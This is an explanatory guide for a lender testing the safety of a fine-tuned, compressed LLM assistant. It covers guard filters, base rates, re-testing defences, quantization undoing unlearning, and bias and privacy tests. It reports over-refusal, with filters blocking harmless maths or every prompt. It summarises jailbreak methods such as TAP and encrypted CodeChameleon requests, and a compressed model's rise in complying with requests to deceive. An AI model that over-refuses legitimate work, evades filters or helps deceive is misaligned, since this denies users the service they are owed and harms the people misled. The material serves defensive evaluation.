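Judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, as Young recommends, seems wrong as a way to choose one. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest gap, but it caught only half the harmful prompts and handled only 65.7% of the harmless ones correctly. In 11.1% of its outputs, it answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, so the surrounding software should never treat a missing verdict as "safe".

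### Fine-tuning the guard itself

A lender might consider fine-tuning a guard that performs badly. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports how three guards changed after three epochs of LoRA training, at 4-bit precision, on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The test used 20 harmful prompts and counted refusals by keyword. Granite Guardian 3.0-2B went from 17 refusals to none, though none of its 20 outputs was a harmful answer either. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, and Llama Guard 3 went from one to three.

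Granite Guardian's internals changed just as drastically. In the last layer, the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 20.39 units to 0.04. Unlike the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B described earlier, this guard apparently could no longer tell the two kinds of prompt apart. A drop this large might also mean that the run broke the model altogether.

A serious weakness of the experiment is that it counts refusals, although a guard's job is to classify requests. The unmodified Llama Guard 3 "refused" only one prompt in 20, probably because its verdict "unsafe" doesn't match a refusal keyword. Training on Alpaca also teaches a model to answer questions, whereas the lender would train its guard on labelled examples of safe and unsafe requests. So harmless training can ruin a guard, but we can't tell from these figures how often sensible training would.

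A larger test of WildGuard supports the same conclusion. Its harmful-compliance rate over four benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. A proposed defence penalises changes to the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts. It reduced the rate to 3.6% and restored 15 of Granite Guardian's 17 refusals.

Compressing a guard can also lower its accuracy. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image guard, reports that with a 4-bit key-value cache, accuracy fell on nine of ten test sets, by up to 9 points.

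### What filters do achieve

Filters can still be useful. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters with seven main models against ten published methods of writing manipulative prompts. Without a filter, one method, TAP, got harmful answers from Mistral-7B 98% of the time. With Llama Guard checking both prompts and answers, only 8% of the TAP prompts went unflagged.

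The second filter, which checks the model's answers, helps when the request is disguised. CodeChameleon encrypts a harmful request and asks the model to decode it. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard flagged 43% of these requests and 74% of the answers, and 20% got past both filters.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. But a deployer has to choose its filter in advance, and one of the six, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt. Most of the attacks weren't designed to evade filters, either. The table gives results on 417 plainly harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on similar topics.

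| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 (a general-purpose OpenAI model) | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues link to Llama Guard 3-8B as the version they used. If they did use it, the same guard caught 96% of harmful prompts in their test, 65.5% of harmful items in Hu's and 21.8% in Young's, so none of these figures is a general detection rate for Llama Guard 3. Most of Young's harmful prompts were role-play scripts and other tricks that people had used against chatbots, and these may contain little that a guard trained to spot harmful content would flag. Differences in how each team prompted the guard could also contribute.

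False alarms vary just as much. With every setting at its strictest, the three platforms Unit 42 tested blocked 0.1%, 0.6% and 13.1% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while their input filters caught 53%, 91% and 92% of manipulative prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts the third platform blocked, 95 were maths questions, and blocking those would inconvenience loan officers.

### Why rare harm changes everything

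Suppose the lender's assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 harmful requests and flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. That makes 2,088 flags, of which 4.3% are correct. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

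share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table keeps the same filter and changes only the traffic.

| Harmful requests in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (a balanced benchmark) | 45,000 | 1,000 | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31.3% | 97.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% | 98.0% |

A vendor that tested on a balanced benchmark could truthfully advertise 94% accuracy and say that 98% of flags are correct. On the lender's traffic, accuracy would rise, but a much smaller share of flags would be correct. Accuracy is especially misleading here because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

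*HALLMARK* (2026) gives an example from another field, the detection of faulty citations. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. The ranking of tools is the same whatever share of citations is faulty, because it depends on the ratio of each tool's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. This holds only if both rates stay the same on the new material, and Young's results show how much the detection rate can change.

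Rarity also affects which filter is best. Hu uses a formula for the expected cost per request, where λ is the cost of a missed harmful request measured in false alarms:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then by Unit 42's figures the second platform is better than the first only if a miss is more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The third is better than the second only if a miss is more than about 7,700 times as bad. A lender might accept 13 extra false alarms to catch one more harmful request, but probably not 7,700. These numbers are rough because the first platform's false-alarm rate is based on a single blocked prompt.

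### What to reuse and what to measure again

| Vendor's figure | Reuse it? | How the lender gets its own |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories and languages covered | Yes, to rule guards out | No measurement needed |
| Speed and running cost | As a rough guide | Time the guard on its own hardware |
| Ranking against other guards | Only to draw up a shortlist | Compare the shortlist on its own material |
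| False-alarm rate | No | Run the guard on real traffic without blocking |
| Detection rate | No | Write new harmful requests and answers |
| Accuracy, F1 and share of correct flags | No | Have people read a random sample of flags |
| Recommended threshold | As a starting point | Set it from scores on its own harmless traffic |

It is easy to overlook which types of harm a filter covers. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items in Hu's test, partly because its policy covers only four types. A filter with no category for discriminatory lending, for example, is unlikely to catch it.

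The lender can measure false alarms by logging the guard's verdicts for a few weeks without acting on them, while staff read a random sample of the flagged requests. In the example above, about nine of every 200 flagged requests would be harmful. A benchmark can't replace this step. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes filters that did reasonably well on benchmarks but refused so many harmless requests in deployment that they were almost unusable.

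Staff can't measure the detection rate from ordinary traffic, because only ten of the 97,912 requests that passed the filter were harmful, and they would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. They need to write harmful requests in the style of the assistant's users, and keep them unpublished so that they don't end up in a guard's training data. To test an output filter, they also need harmful answers in the assistant's style, which they may have to write themselves if the assistant refuses too often to supply enough.

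The lender can then set a threshold based on how many false alarms it can tolerate. If it can tolerate 100 in 100,000 requests, it uses the score that only 0.1% of its harmless requests exceed. It then measures detection at that threshold on examples it didn't use to choose it. If the main model changes, the lender has to test the output filter again. The input filter's results still hold unless the guard, its settings or the users' requests have changed.

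## How should a test on one's own model be set up?

Suppose the lender patches its fine-tuned model with a weight repair whose paper reports that harmful compliance fell from 20% to 5%. It compresses the patched model, tests the finished assistant with harmful requests and finds that it fulfils 30% of them. (These figures and the lender's other test results in this section are invented.) This shows that the assistant isn't ready, but it doesn't identify the cause. The patch may have failed, fine-tuning on the loan files may have done unusual damage, compression may have undone the repair, or the lender's judge may be stricter than the paper's. A stepwise re-test can separate these causes by starting from the paper's conditions and changing them one at a time until they match the lender's.

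### From the paper's conditions to the lender's

The team first writes the published claim as one sentence that names everything the result depends on, for example, "On model M at 16 bits, a patch of strength 0.5 lowers harmful compliance on test set T, as scored by judge J, from 20% to 5%." If the paper doesn't give enough detail to complete the sentence, nobody can properly reproduce the result, and it's better to learn that before paying for computing time. Next to each part of the claim, the team writes its own condition, which should include differences that look trivial, such as the version of the serving software.

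The team then freezes the test configuration so that only the factor under test changes between measurements. Seth and colleagues, for example, list the exact version of each main software package, use one random seed throughout, and always have the model pick its most probable next word. They also chose a slower way of running the model because its results are more repeatable. Recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, helps the team later confirm that it is shipping the file it tested. Even so, Microsoft warns in its guide to fine-tuning on its Azure cloud service that two runs with the same seed and settings can occasionally differ.

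The lender should next reproduce the published result on the paper's own model, which checks the lender's test setup as much as the paper. If the lender gets 6% instead of the published 5%, its test software, prompt template and judge are probably working. If it gets 25%, the team should look for its own mistakes first and then write to the defence's developers, who may know of a missing setting or a newer checkpoint. TAR's developers, for example, asked Qi and colleagues to use their corrected checkpoint. If the result still doesn't reproduce, the lender should stop relying on the published figure but can continue with its own measurements.

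| Step | What changes | What a much worse result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A mistake in the set-up, a detail missing from the paper, or a different version of the defence |
| 2 | The random seed | The published figure came from a lucky run |
| 3 | The judge | The two judges define harm differently |
| 4 | The test prompts | The defence covers some kinds of request better than others |
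| 5 | The model, now the lender's original download | The defence doesn't suit this model or needs new settings |
| 6 | Fine-tuning on the loan files | Fine-tuning weakened the model, the defence or both |
| 7 | Compression to 4 bits | Rounding removed some of the repair or some of the model's own refusals |
| 8 | Template, system prompt, sampling, cache and filters as in the live service | A live setting changes the model's behaviour |

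The team chooses the judge and the prompts before working on the model so that it can measure every later version the same way. Changing the judge is easy, because the team can use the new one to rescore answers it has already collected.

Qi and colleagues worked like this when they re-tested RepNoise and TAR. They also used only the kind of attack that each paper said its defence could withstand. A deployer should do the same in the early steps, because a failure under harsher conditions doesn't disprove the paper's claim.

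The method has a weakness because some factors interact. A template might make no difference at 16 bits but a large difference at 4 bits, so the step that appears to cause the drop would depend on the order of the steps. Chance also shifts every measurement a little, so the team should only try to explain large drops.

### Comparing four versions

Once the lender is ready to test its own model, the most useful comparison has four arms: the original model with and without the defence, and the modified model with and without it. All four must answer the same prompts under the same settings. For simplicity, this example assumes that the lender's original download gives the same results as the paper's model.

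| Harmful compliance (invented figures) | Without the defence | With the defence | Removed by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 5% | 15 points, or 75% |
| Modified model | 45% | 30% | 15 points, or 33% |

The defence cuts the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer by 15 percentage points on both models, from 20% to 5% on the original and from 45% to 30% on the modified one. It therefore stops three-quarters of the harmful answers the original model would otherwise give, but only a third of the modified model's, which leaves the modified model with six times the published 5% rate.

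A vendor could accurately describe the published result as "15 points lower" or "75% lower", but the two descriptions lead to different predictions for the lender. If the 15-point reduction carries over, the modified model with the defence will fulfil 30% of harmful requests. If the 75% reduction carries over, it will fulfil about 11%. The paper's two figures don't show which is more likely, so the lender has to measure the rate on the modified model.

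Teams are most likely to skip the undefended modified model, since nobody plans to ship it. Without that arm, the lender would see harmful compliance rise from 5% to 30% after modification and probably conclude that the defence had stopped working. If it then removed the defence, the figure would rise to 45%. With all four arms, the lender can see that modification added 25 points with or without the defence, so the first thing to fix is the fine-tuning or the compression.

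The team should also put harmless requests to all four versions, because the table above can't reveal over-refusal.

### A control for defences that act during training

The four-arm comparison works for a patch or a filter, which the lender can add to both the original and the modified model. It doesn't work for a defence that changes the fine-tuning run itself, because that defence can't be applied to the original model without fine-tuning it. For such a defence, the lender needs two fine-tuned models, one trained with the defence and one without, plus the original model to measure how much each has changed.

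The undefended run must use the same data and the same number of steps (updates to the weights) as the defended run. Seth and colleagues match the step counts so that a method can't look good merely because it altered the course of training. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning takes 300 steps and the defended run stops after 100. The defended model may refuse more often only because it has had less time to drift, and an undefended model stopped at 100 steps might refuse just as often. Stopping early can also make a defence look worse, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often declined early in training and then recovered.

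Matching the steps isn't always enough. If a defence spends every third step on examples of refusals, only 200 of its 300 steps teach the model about loans. A second undefended run that mixes in the same refusal examples would show whether the method adds anything beyond the extra data. The team should also compare scores on loan tasks, because a defence that preserves refusals by stopping the model from learning is useless.

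One undefended run is a weak control if results vary a lot between runs. Fraser and colleagues set out to study defences, but found they first needed to measure how much safety scores move with the seed, the number of epochs and the sampling of answers. They examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. A lender can't examine that many, but training the undefended version two or three times with different seeds would give it a rough idea of the variation.

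### Defend first or compress first?

The lender's patch works on 16-bit weights, so the lender has to apply it before compressing the model. Experiments on unlearning show how this order can fail. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities retained 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed, and 83% after compression to 4 bits by plain rounding. One method without such protection seemed to keep working after compression, but only because it had ruined the model.

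*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes this to the size of the rounding step, which is about 16 times larger at 4 bits than at 8. Unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging other abilities. In the group of weights described earlier, the 4-bit step was 0.25. If a defence moves one of those weights from 0.30 to 0.32, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. With the 8-bit step of about 0.014, they round to 0.303 and 0.317, which keeps most of the change. If nearly all the weights round to the same values with and without the defence, compression has in effect restored the undefended model.

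Some of the defence can survive, because a weight near a rounding boundary may round to the next level. If the weights are spread evenly between the 4-bit levels, a shift of 0.02 would change the rounded value of about 8% of them. This estimate doesn't show whether the defence depends on those weights.

Quality checks may not reveal that compressing a model has undone its unlearning. *DurableUn* (2026) compares seven unlearning methods and finds that 4-bit rounding brought back forgotten content while barely changing accuracy on the material the model was meant to keep. The method that forgot best was also the most fragile. These results come from one seed and mainly from simulated rounding of LoRA's added matrices, so they are less direct evidence about compressing a whole model.

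Other unlearning methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one whose effect lasted at 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports mixed but mostly good results for another. For a set of news articles, 4-bit compression raised the model's two memorisation scores from 1.10 to 5.79 and from 19.37 to 28.80, but both stayed below those of a compressed model retrained without the articles. For a set of books, neither score rose. Both sets of results come from the papers that proposed the methods, and all of this evidence concerns unlearning, so refusals may behave differently. A weak patch is presumably at more risk than a strong one, because it changes the weights less.

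Q-resafe avoids the problem by repairing the model after compression, while Tan and colleagues build the repair into the compression step. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data that was 5% harmful, and its harmfulness score fell from 40.38 to 7.88 after they compressed it with their method. A lender repeating this test would also need a copy compressed in the ordinary way, because rounding alone can change the score.

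No general rule settles which change to make first. For combinations of pruning and quantization, *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?* (2026) recommends making the weaker change first and the stronger one later. A small patch followed by 4-bit rounding would follow that advice, but it resembles the order that failed in the unlearning experiments. The advice is about preserving a model's general performance, whereas the lender also needs the patch to still work after rounding.

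So whatever the order, the finished model should be tested. Agnihotri and colleagues reach the same conclusion about compressed models in general. When they compressed Qwen3-4B to 4 bits with a simple method, its score on a truthfulness quiz barely changed (from 51.47% to 51.86%), but its compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.67% to 53.67%.

The finished product includes the software around the model, so the lender should send its test requests through the same connection that the loan officers' software will use, with the live system prompt and filters. If it loads the checkpoint directly into a test program, it can miss cache compression, a wrong template or a filter that someone forgot to switch on. The system prompt matters even if it looks harmless. Microsoft tells its customers to use the same system prompt in service as in training, because the model might otherwise not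 perform as expected.

### Fixing the pass mark in advance

A team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results, perhaps with a launch date approaching, will be tempted to choose one that the system meets. The lender should write its thresholds down before the first test of the finished assistant. They might look like this:

| Measure | Passes if | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
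| Harmful compliance | No more than 10% | 30% | Fail |
| Harmful compliance compared with the undefended original | No more than 3 points higher | 10 points higher | Fail |
| Over-refusal of loan officers' ordinary requests | No more than 4% | 3% | Pass |
| Accuracy on loan tasks compared with the unpatched model | No more than 2 points lower | 1 point lower | Pass |

The 15-point reduction helps the team decide what to fix, but none of these thresholds uses it, because users will be exposed to the 30% that remains. The 10% limit is a judgement about how much harm the lender can accept, and there's no standard figure. Separate limits for different kinds of harm are safer than one limit on the average, since a good average could hide a complete failure on fair lending.

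*The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends blocking a release after any drop in safety, even if the model improves at its task. Taken literally, this rule is too strict. It needs a margin, because chance alone would produce a measured drop nearly half the time if a change had no real effect. The post's staffing advice seems sounder. It suggests that different staff be responsible for the safety test and the task test, and that one named person answer for the checkpoint in service and be able to block its release.

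If the assistant fails the test, the team doesn't launch it and uses the stepwise results to choose a remedy. If the damage appears during fine-tuning, the team could try a different checkpoint or change the training data. If it appears during compression, using 8-bit weights may be enough to fix it. If the defence does little on this model, the team can retune it or try another. It could also add a filter, or restrict the assistant to fewer users and tasks.

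The lender should develop the remedy on one set of prompts and run the new pass-or-fail test on another. Otherwise the remedy may fix the answers to the test prompts and little else. The lender should also limit how many versions it tests. If each unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five passes is 41%.

### When to test again

| Later change | What to run again |
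|---|---|
| Any further fine-tuning | The modified model with and without the defence, then the finished assistant |
| New precision, file format or compression tool | The same |
| New serving software, cache setting, template or system prompt | The finished assistant |
| New guard model or threshold | The filter's own tests, then the finished assistant |
| New judge | No new answers needed, but the new judge must rescore the stored answers from every version |
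| New group of users, language or purpose | All four versions, with new prompts |
| A newly published attack that users could copy | The finished assistant, against that attack |

Teams can easily overlook further fine-tuning because cloud platforms make it routine. Microsoft lets customers use an already fine-tuned OpenAI model as the starting point for another round, and each round produces an untested checkpoint. Running the full test after every small change would be expensive, so a team could run a short fixed test each time and the full test whenever the short one shows a clear change. The short test will catch a collapse but probably miss a modest decline. Modest declines can add up, so the team should also run the full test after several small changes.

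### Tools and provider checks

Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can run most of these comparisons. The tester supplies prompts, a way of getting answers and a scorer, and can then run the same test on each version and log every answer. *TamperTest* builds on Inspect and measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, which could help a team see when the damage occurs and choose a checkpoint. It was designed for deliberate attacks, so the lender would have to adapt it to its own training run.

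SafeTune covers more of the process. Seth and colleagues include seven sets of harmful prompts, about 4,000 in all, and a separate set of 1,320 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts to measure over-refusal. The library scores a model the same way before and after a repair. Its release tool accepts a version only if it meets safety thresholds, and can restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. One settings file can store a whole run, which makes the run easier to repeat.

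SafeTune has two drawbacks for the lender. The published results all use 16-bit weights, so the lender would have to make sure it was testing its 4-bit version. The licence allows free use for research, evaluation and audit but prohibits commercial exploitation, so a lender preparing a commercial product should ask whether its use is allowed, or buy a licence.

Some cloud providers also test the models that customers fine-tune on their platforms. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Azure checks GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 in two stages. It first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness, and stops the job if it finds material above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent in any of those categories. A customer whose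 model fails gets a message naming the categories and doesn't pay for the training.

This checks the fine-tuned model itself, but it covers less than the lender wants to know. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers can't change them or link them to their own filter settings. The service keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", so a customer can't use it to measure drift or to compare a model with and without a defence. Help with loan fraud doesn't obviously fall under any of the categories.

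Azure can also deploy a model automatically when training succeeds, as Microsoft explains in its fine-tuning guide. A team that wants to run its own tests first should leave that option off.

For those tests, Microsoft offers a service in which one GPT-4o model writes hostile requests to the customer's application and another labels the answers by severity. The service tests the running application, so it can include the customer's own prompts and filters. Microsoft also provides ready-made safety judges for answers that a team has already collected. Either could save a small team a lot of work, although the team would still need prompts about its own field.

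OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a similar check with 13 categories, including illicit advice, and a separate pass mark for each. Customers can see which categories failed. The guide also tells them to run their own evaluations. However, OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

A provider's check can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes repeating a fine-tuning job with the same data, seed and settings, only for the second model to fail the safety check that the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since rolled out an update to prevent this. This is one user's account, but it's a good reason to record the date of any result from a provider's check and not to treat the check as a fixed standard.

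Providers may eventually use AI agents for this work. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score. The agent caught 56.2% of deliberate attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. It had more difficulty detecting subtle, unintended damage from harmless data, which is the lender's main concern.

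### The minimum for a small team

A team with one engineer and a few days can skip reproducing the published result and testing the defence on the original model. It then can't tell whether the published effect carried over to its own model, but it can still find out whether its assistant is safe enough to launch and whether the defence helps, which matter more.

The test needs three versions: the original model, the modified model without the defence, and the finished assistant with the defence. Both modified versions should run at the precision and settings planned for deployment. The team writes down its thresholds, then gives every version the same harmful and ordinary requests. With 200 harmful and 100 ordinary requests, one person could read all 900 answers in seven or eight hours, at half a minute each. Whether 200 harmful requests are enough depends on how small a difference the team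 needs to detect. Microsoft's Azure has a deployment type for evaluating candidate models that carries no hourly hosting fee.

Because this version skips the reproduction step, the team needs another way to check its test setup. It can give the judge a few plain refusals and a few obviously harmful answers and see whether the judge labels them correctly. This takes minutes and would catch a judge that labels everything safe.

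The most informative answers to read are those to requests that the original model declined and the finished assistant fulfilled. They show how the modification made the model less safe, often more clearly than a percentage does.

If the assistant fails, the team can test the patched model at 16 bits first instead of working through every step. A good result points to compression or the live settings as the cause, while a bad one points to fine-tuning or the defence. A team with only an afternoon should test the finished assistant with the defence on and then off.

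## Which behaviours should be checked?

A test can find damage only in the behaviours it measures. Seth and colleagues, for example, tested the credit-risk assistant described earlier on both general refusals and the behaviour that matters most to a lender. The table shows their results at each stage, along with a score for the quality of the assistant's decisions.

| Version | General harmful requests refused | Hostile fair-lending prompts refused | Fair-lending answers showing bias | Decision quality |
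|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The final version beats the original on general refusals and decision quality, yet it gives more biased answers about fair lending.

The original model already performed very poorly. The test probably used 24 prompts. The original model refused only two and showed bias in 16 answers, and the fine-tuned model showed bias in 23. A lender whose only rule was "no worse than the original" would accept a model that cites sex, religion or something similar in two out of three answers, so the lender also needs an absolute limit on biased answers.

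Refusal rate may not be the best measure here. If none of the refusals counted as biased, the original model gave six unbiased answers without refusing, and fine-tuning reduced that to one. When a loan officer asks a loaded question, an answer that sticks to income and debts may be useful, but a refusal rate doesn't count it as a success.

Repairing the assistant with strong steering in the later layers, where most of the damage lay, made it much less useful. Gentler steering in the early layers worked better. Seth and colleagues also filtered the outputs but did not report the filter's separate effect, so users might see fewer biased answers than the table suggests.

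### Working back from the deployment

A lender can draw up its own list by asking who will use the assistant, what it can do, what harm a wrong answer would cause, and which behaviours the defence is supposed to protect or could disrupt.

Loan officers write in professional language and seldom ask for bomb-making instructions. If applicants can use the assistant too, the lender should expect more languages and more attempts to manipulate it. An assistant that only drafts text does harm when someone acts on it, while one that can open credit files or send letters can do harm directly. A wrong answer might lead to an unlawful rejection, an unaffordable loan, or one applicant's details appearing in another's letter. General sets of harmful requests contain few cases like these. They are still worth running because they take little effort and can show that a modification has disrupted the model's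 behaviour, but they measure only a small part of the lender's risk.

Which behaviours to check also depends on the defence. A patch that strengthens refusals could make the assistant refuse harmless requests, and unlearning material about fraud could make it worse at spotting fraud. TAR similarly made a model worse at school maths.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* applies similar reasoning to hospitals. It pairs emergency triage with a test of irrelevant detail, psychiatric intake with emotional language, and the reconciliation of conflicting records with contradictions. GPT-5 coped best with irrelevant detail, but contradictions swayed it more than any of the other three large models. It could therefore suit one department and be a poor choice for another. (The study's pass marks are provisional, since nobody has checked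 them against real clinical outcomes.)

The table gives a starting point for most deployers.

| Behaviour | A current test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | StrongREJECT: direct requests for harmful help | Harms specific to the deployer's field |
| Over-refusal | XSTest: harmless requests that sound dangerous | Staff's legitimate questions about fraud or money laundering |
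| Domain-specific harm | A set written by the team, like the fair-lending prompts above | Harms that nobody on the team thought of |
| Bias in open-ended text | CEB: articles to continue from a stereotyped opening | Bias in ordinary letters and advice |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: questions that invite common falsehoods | Errors about the deployer's own products and files |
| Privacy leakage | Extraction probes: attempts to make the model reveal training records | Records that a different wording would have drawn out |
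| Long conversations | A three-turn version of MBTP, a stereotype test | Pressure that builds over many turns |
| Tool use | AgentDojo: hostile instructions hidden in material the assistant reads | The deployer's own tools and permissions |
| Other languages | SORRY-Bench-Multilingual: 440 harmful requests in each of nine languages | Other languages, and requests that arise only locally |
| Ordinary capability | MMLU-Redux: exam-style questions | Messy or contradictory documents |

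The lender can start with the public tests for refusal and over-refusal, then add its own pairs of requests. One pair might be "How do I recognise a forged payslip?" and "How do I forge a payslip?" A good assistant answers the first and declines the second, so a model that refuses anything about forgery can't score well on both.

### Bias in open-ended text

Many bias tests are multiple-choice. BBQ, for example, describes two people, leaves out the information needed to answer a question about them, and checks whether the model picks "unknown" or one of the people. A model has more room to bring in a stereotype when it writes a letter than when it picks from a list of answers.

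*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested compressed models on both kinds of task. The open-ended part uses 320 requests in eight languages from the MBTP set. In one, quoted in Ferrara's article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), a landlord asks about tenants who are behind on rent and mentions that some are students and others are middle-aged. The paper's first version (July 2026) reported that compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of harmful requests and chose the unbiased option about 97% of the time, but produced unprompted stereotypes in roughly a quarter of their open-ended answers.

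The paper described this as the main side effect of compression. That conclusion needs the rate for the uncompressed model, which the July comparison didn't include. A revised version includes it, and the table shows how often two AI judges found that an answer endorsed a stereotype.

| Version | Qwen3.6-27B, Claude as judge | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemini as judge | Gemma-4-31B, Claude as judge | Gemma-4-31B, Gemini as judge |
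|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, 16 bits | 29.5% | 27.1% | 31.0% | 27.3% |
| Labelled 4-bit | 30.5% | 26.3% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Labelled 2-bit | 31.9% | 28.8% | 33.4% | 23.7% |

Nearly all the stereotyping was there before compression. With reasoning switched off, as in the table, compression never raised the rate by more than 2.6 points under either judge. The 2-bit Gemma figures are less reliable because more than half of its answers hit the length limit. The July paper was right that a model can pass refusal and multiple-choice tests while giving many stereotyped answers, but this is just as true of uncompressed models.

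Severe compression did cause damage on another test, CEB, which gives a model the opening of an article that stereotypes a group and asks it to continue. The uncompressed models usually challenged the stereotype, corrected it or declined. Compressed versions with at least 4.0 bits per weight did so about as often, but every version at 2.8 bits or below did so 25 to 54 percentage points less often. At 2.8 bits, Qwen often repeated the opening instead, while Gemma at 2.2 bits endorsed the stereotype in 45.1% of its answers, up from 28.2%. The second judge found a rise of only 5 percentage points for Gemma.

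Stereotype endorsement rose most clearly in a 1-bit model that another company had trained from Qwen. The model endorsed stereotypes in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for the original, and still refused 98.8% of harmful requests. Its BBQ score fell by 7.7 points, which might have alerted a careful tester to the problem but not to its size.

A lender using 4-bit weights is probably outside the range where this damage appeared. However, a file labelled 4-bit can average more than 4 bits because some of its weights are kept at higher precision. The Qwen file with that label averaged 5.2 bits. The models Ferrara tested had 27 and 31 billion weights, and smaller ones may be more fragile. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), three smaller models answered 12,148 BBQ questions, and compression to 3 bits turned 6–21% of previously unbiased answers into stereotypical ones. Average scores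 showed little of this change, so the lender should compare the two versions' answers question by question, as well as their averages.

Letting the model reason before it answers reduced stereotyped answers on MBTP by 9.5 to 15.1 points for Qwen but by at most 1.8 points for Gemma, so the lender should test with the reasoning setting it will use in deployment. The lender can also write its own open-ended tasks, such as explaining a rejection to an applicant, and vary only the applicant's name, age or religion.

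### Truthfulness and contradictory information

A truthfulness quiz mostly tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It can miss that a model has become more willing to deceive, as it did for the compressed Qwen3-4B described in the previous section. It also can't show whether an assistant will stick to the evidence in a file when someone disputes it.

The medical stress test covers that situation. Each of 40 cases appears once in a consistent form and once with a contradiction, such as a patient who denies drinking although blood tests point to alcohol-related liver damage. The flip rate is the share of initially correct judgements that the model reverses when it sees the contradiction:

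flip rate = correct judgements reversed / correct judgements at first

Qwen3-8B reversed nine of its 33 correct diagnoses (27.3%), while the version fine-tuned on medical text reversed 14 of 28 (50%). The medical training had apparently made it easier to talk out of a correct answer. According to the study, clean cases gave no warning of this, but the fine-tuned model got five fewer of them right, which would have given a careful tester some warning.

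A low flip rate can also mislead. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B reversed only 5.3% of its judgements, which made it look steadier than GPT-5 at 27.3%. But it extracted far less of the relevant information from noisy cases. The study scores this with an index:

index = recall × purity / log₁₀(answer length in tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of important facts the model found, and purity is the share of its stated facts that were correct. The compressed model scored 1.06 and GPT-5 scored 4.98. A model that identifies few of the details of a case won't revise its conclusion when those details conflict.

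The formula as printed can't produce a score as high as 4.98, so it probably leaves out a scaling factor, and these figures are useful only for comparing models. The study's "full-precision counterpart" is also a different model, Qwen3-Max, so some or all of the gap that the study attributes to compression could come from using a smaller model.

The lender could adapt the method by giving the assistant an application whose stated income matches the payslips, then one in which the applicant insists on a higher figure. The lender should score both whether the assistant keeps to the payslips and how many of the important facts it reports.

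### Privacy

A fine-tuned model can reveal personal data from its training files, and any model can repeat data that someone gave it earlier in a conversation. The lender has to test for both.

In the lender's training data, the application is the input and the decision is the answer that the model learns to produce. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that personal data can leak even when it appears only in the inputs. Small, specialised datasets may reduce the risk but don't remove it. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the model, sometimes reduced leakage more than the alternatives, but it was unstable and could make the model less useful.

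*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies a more targeted attack on models fine-tuned on small medical and legal datasets. The attacker uses the probabilities the model gives to possible next words to try to link a person in the data with sensitive facts about them. Loan officers would normally see only the finished text, which should make the attack harder, but an engineer with access to the model could see the probabilities.

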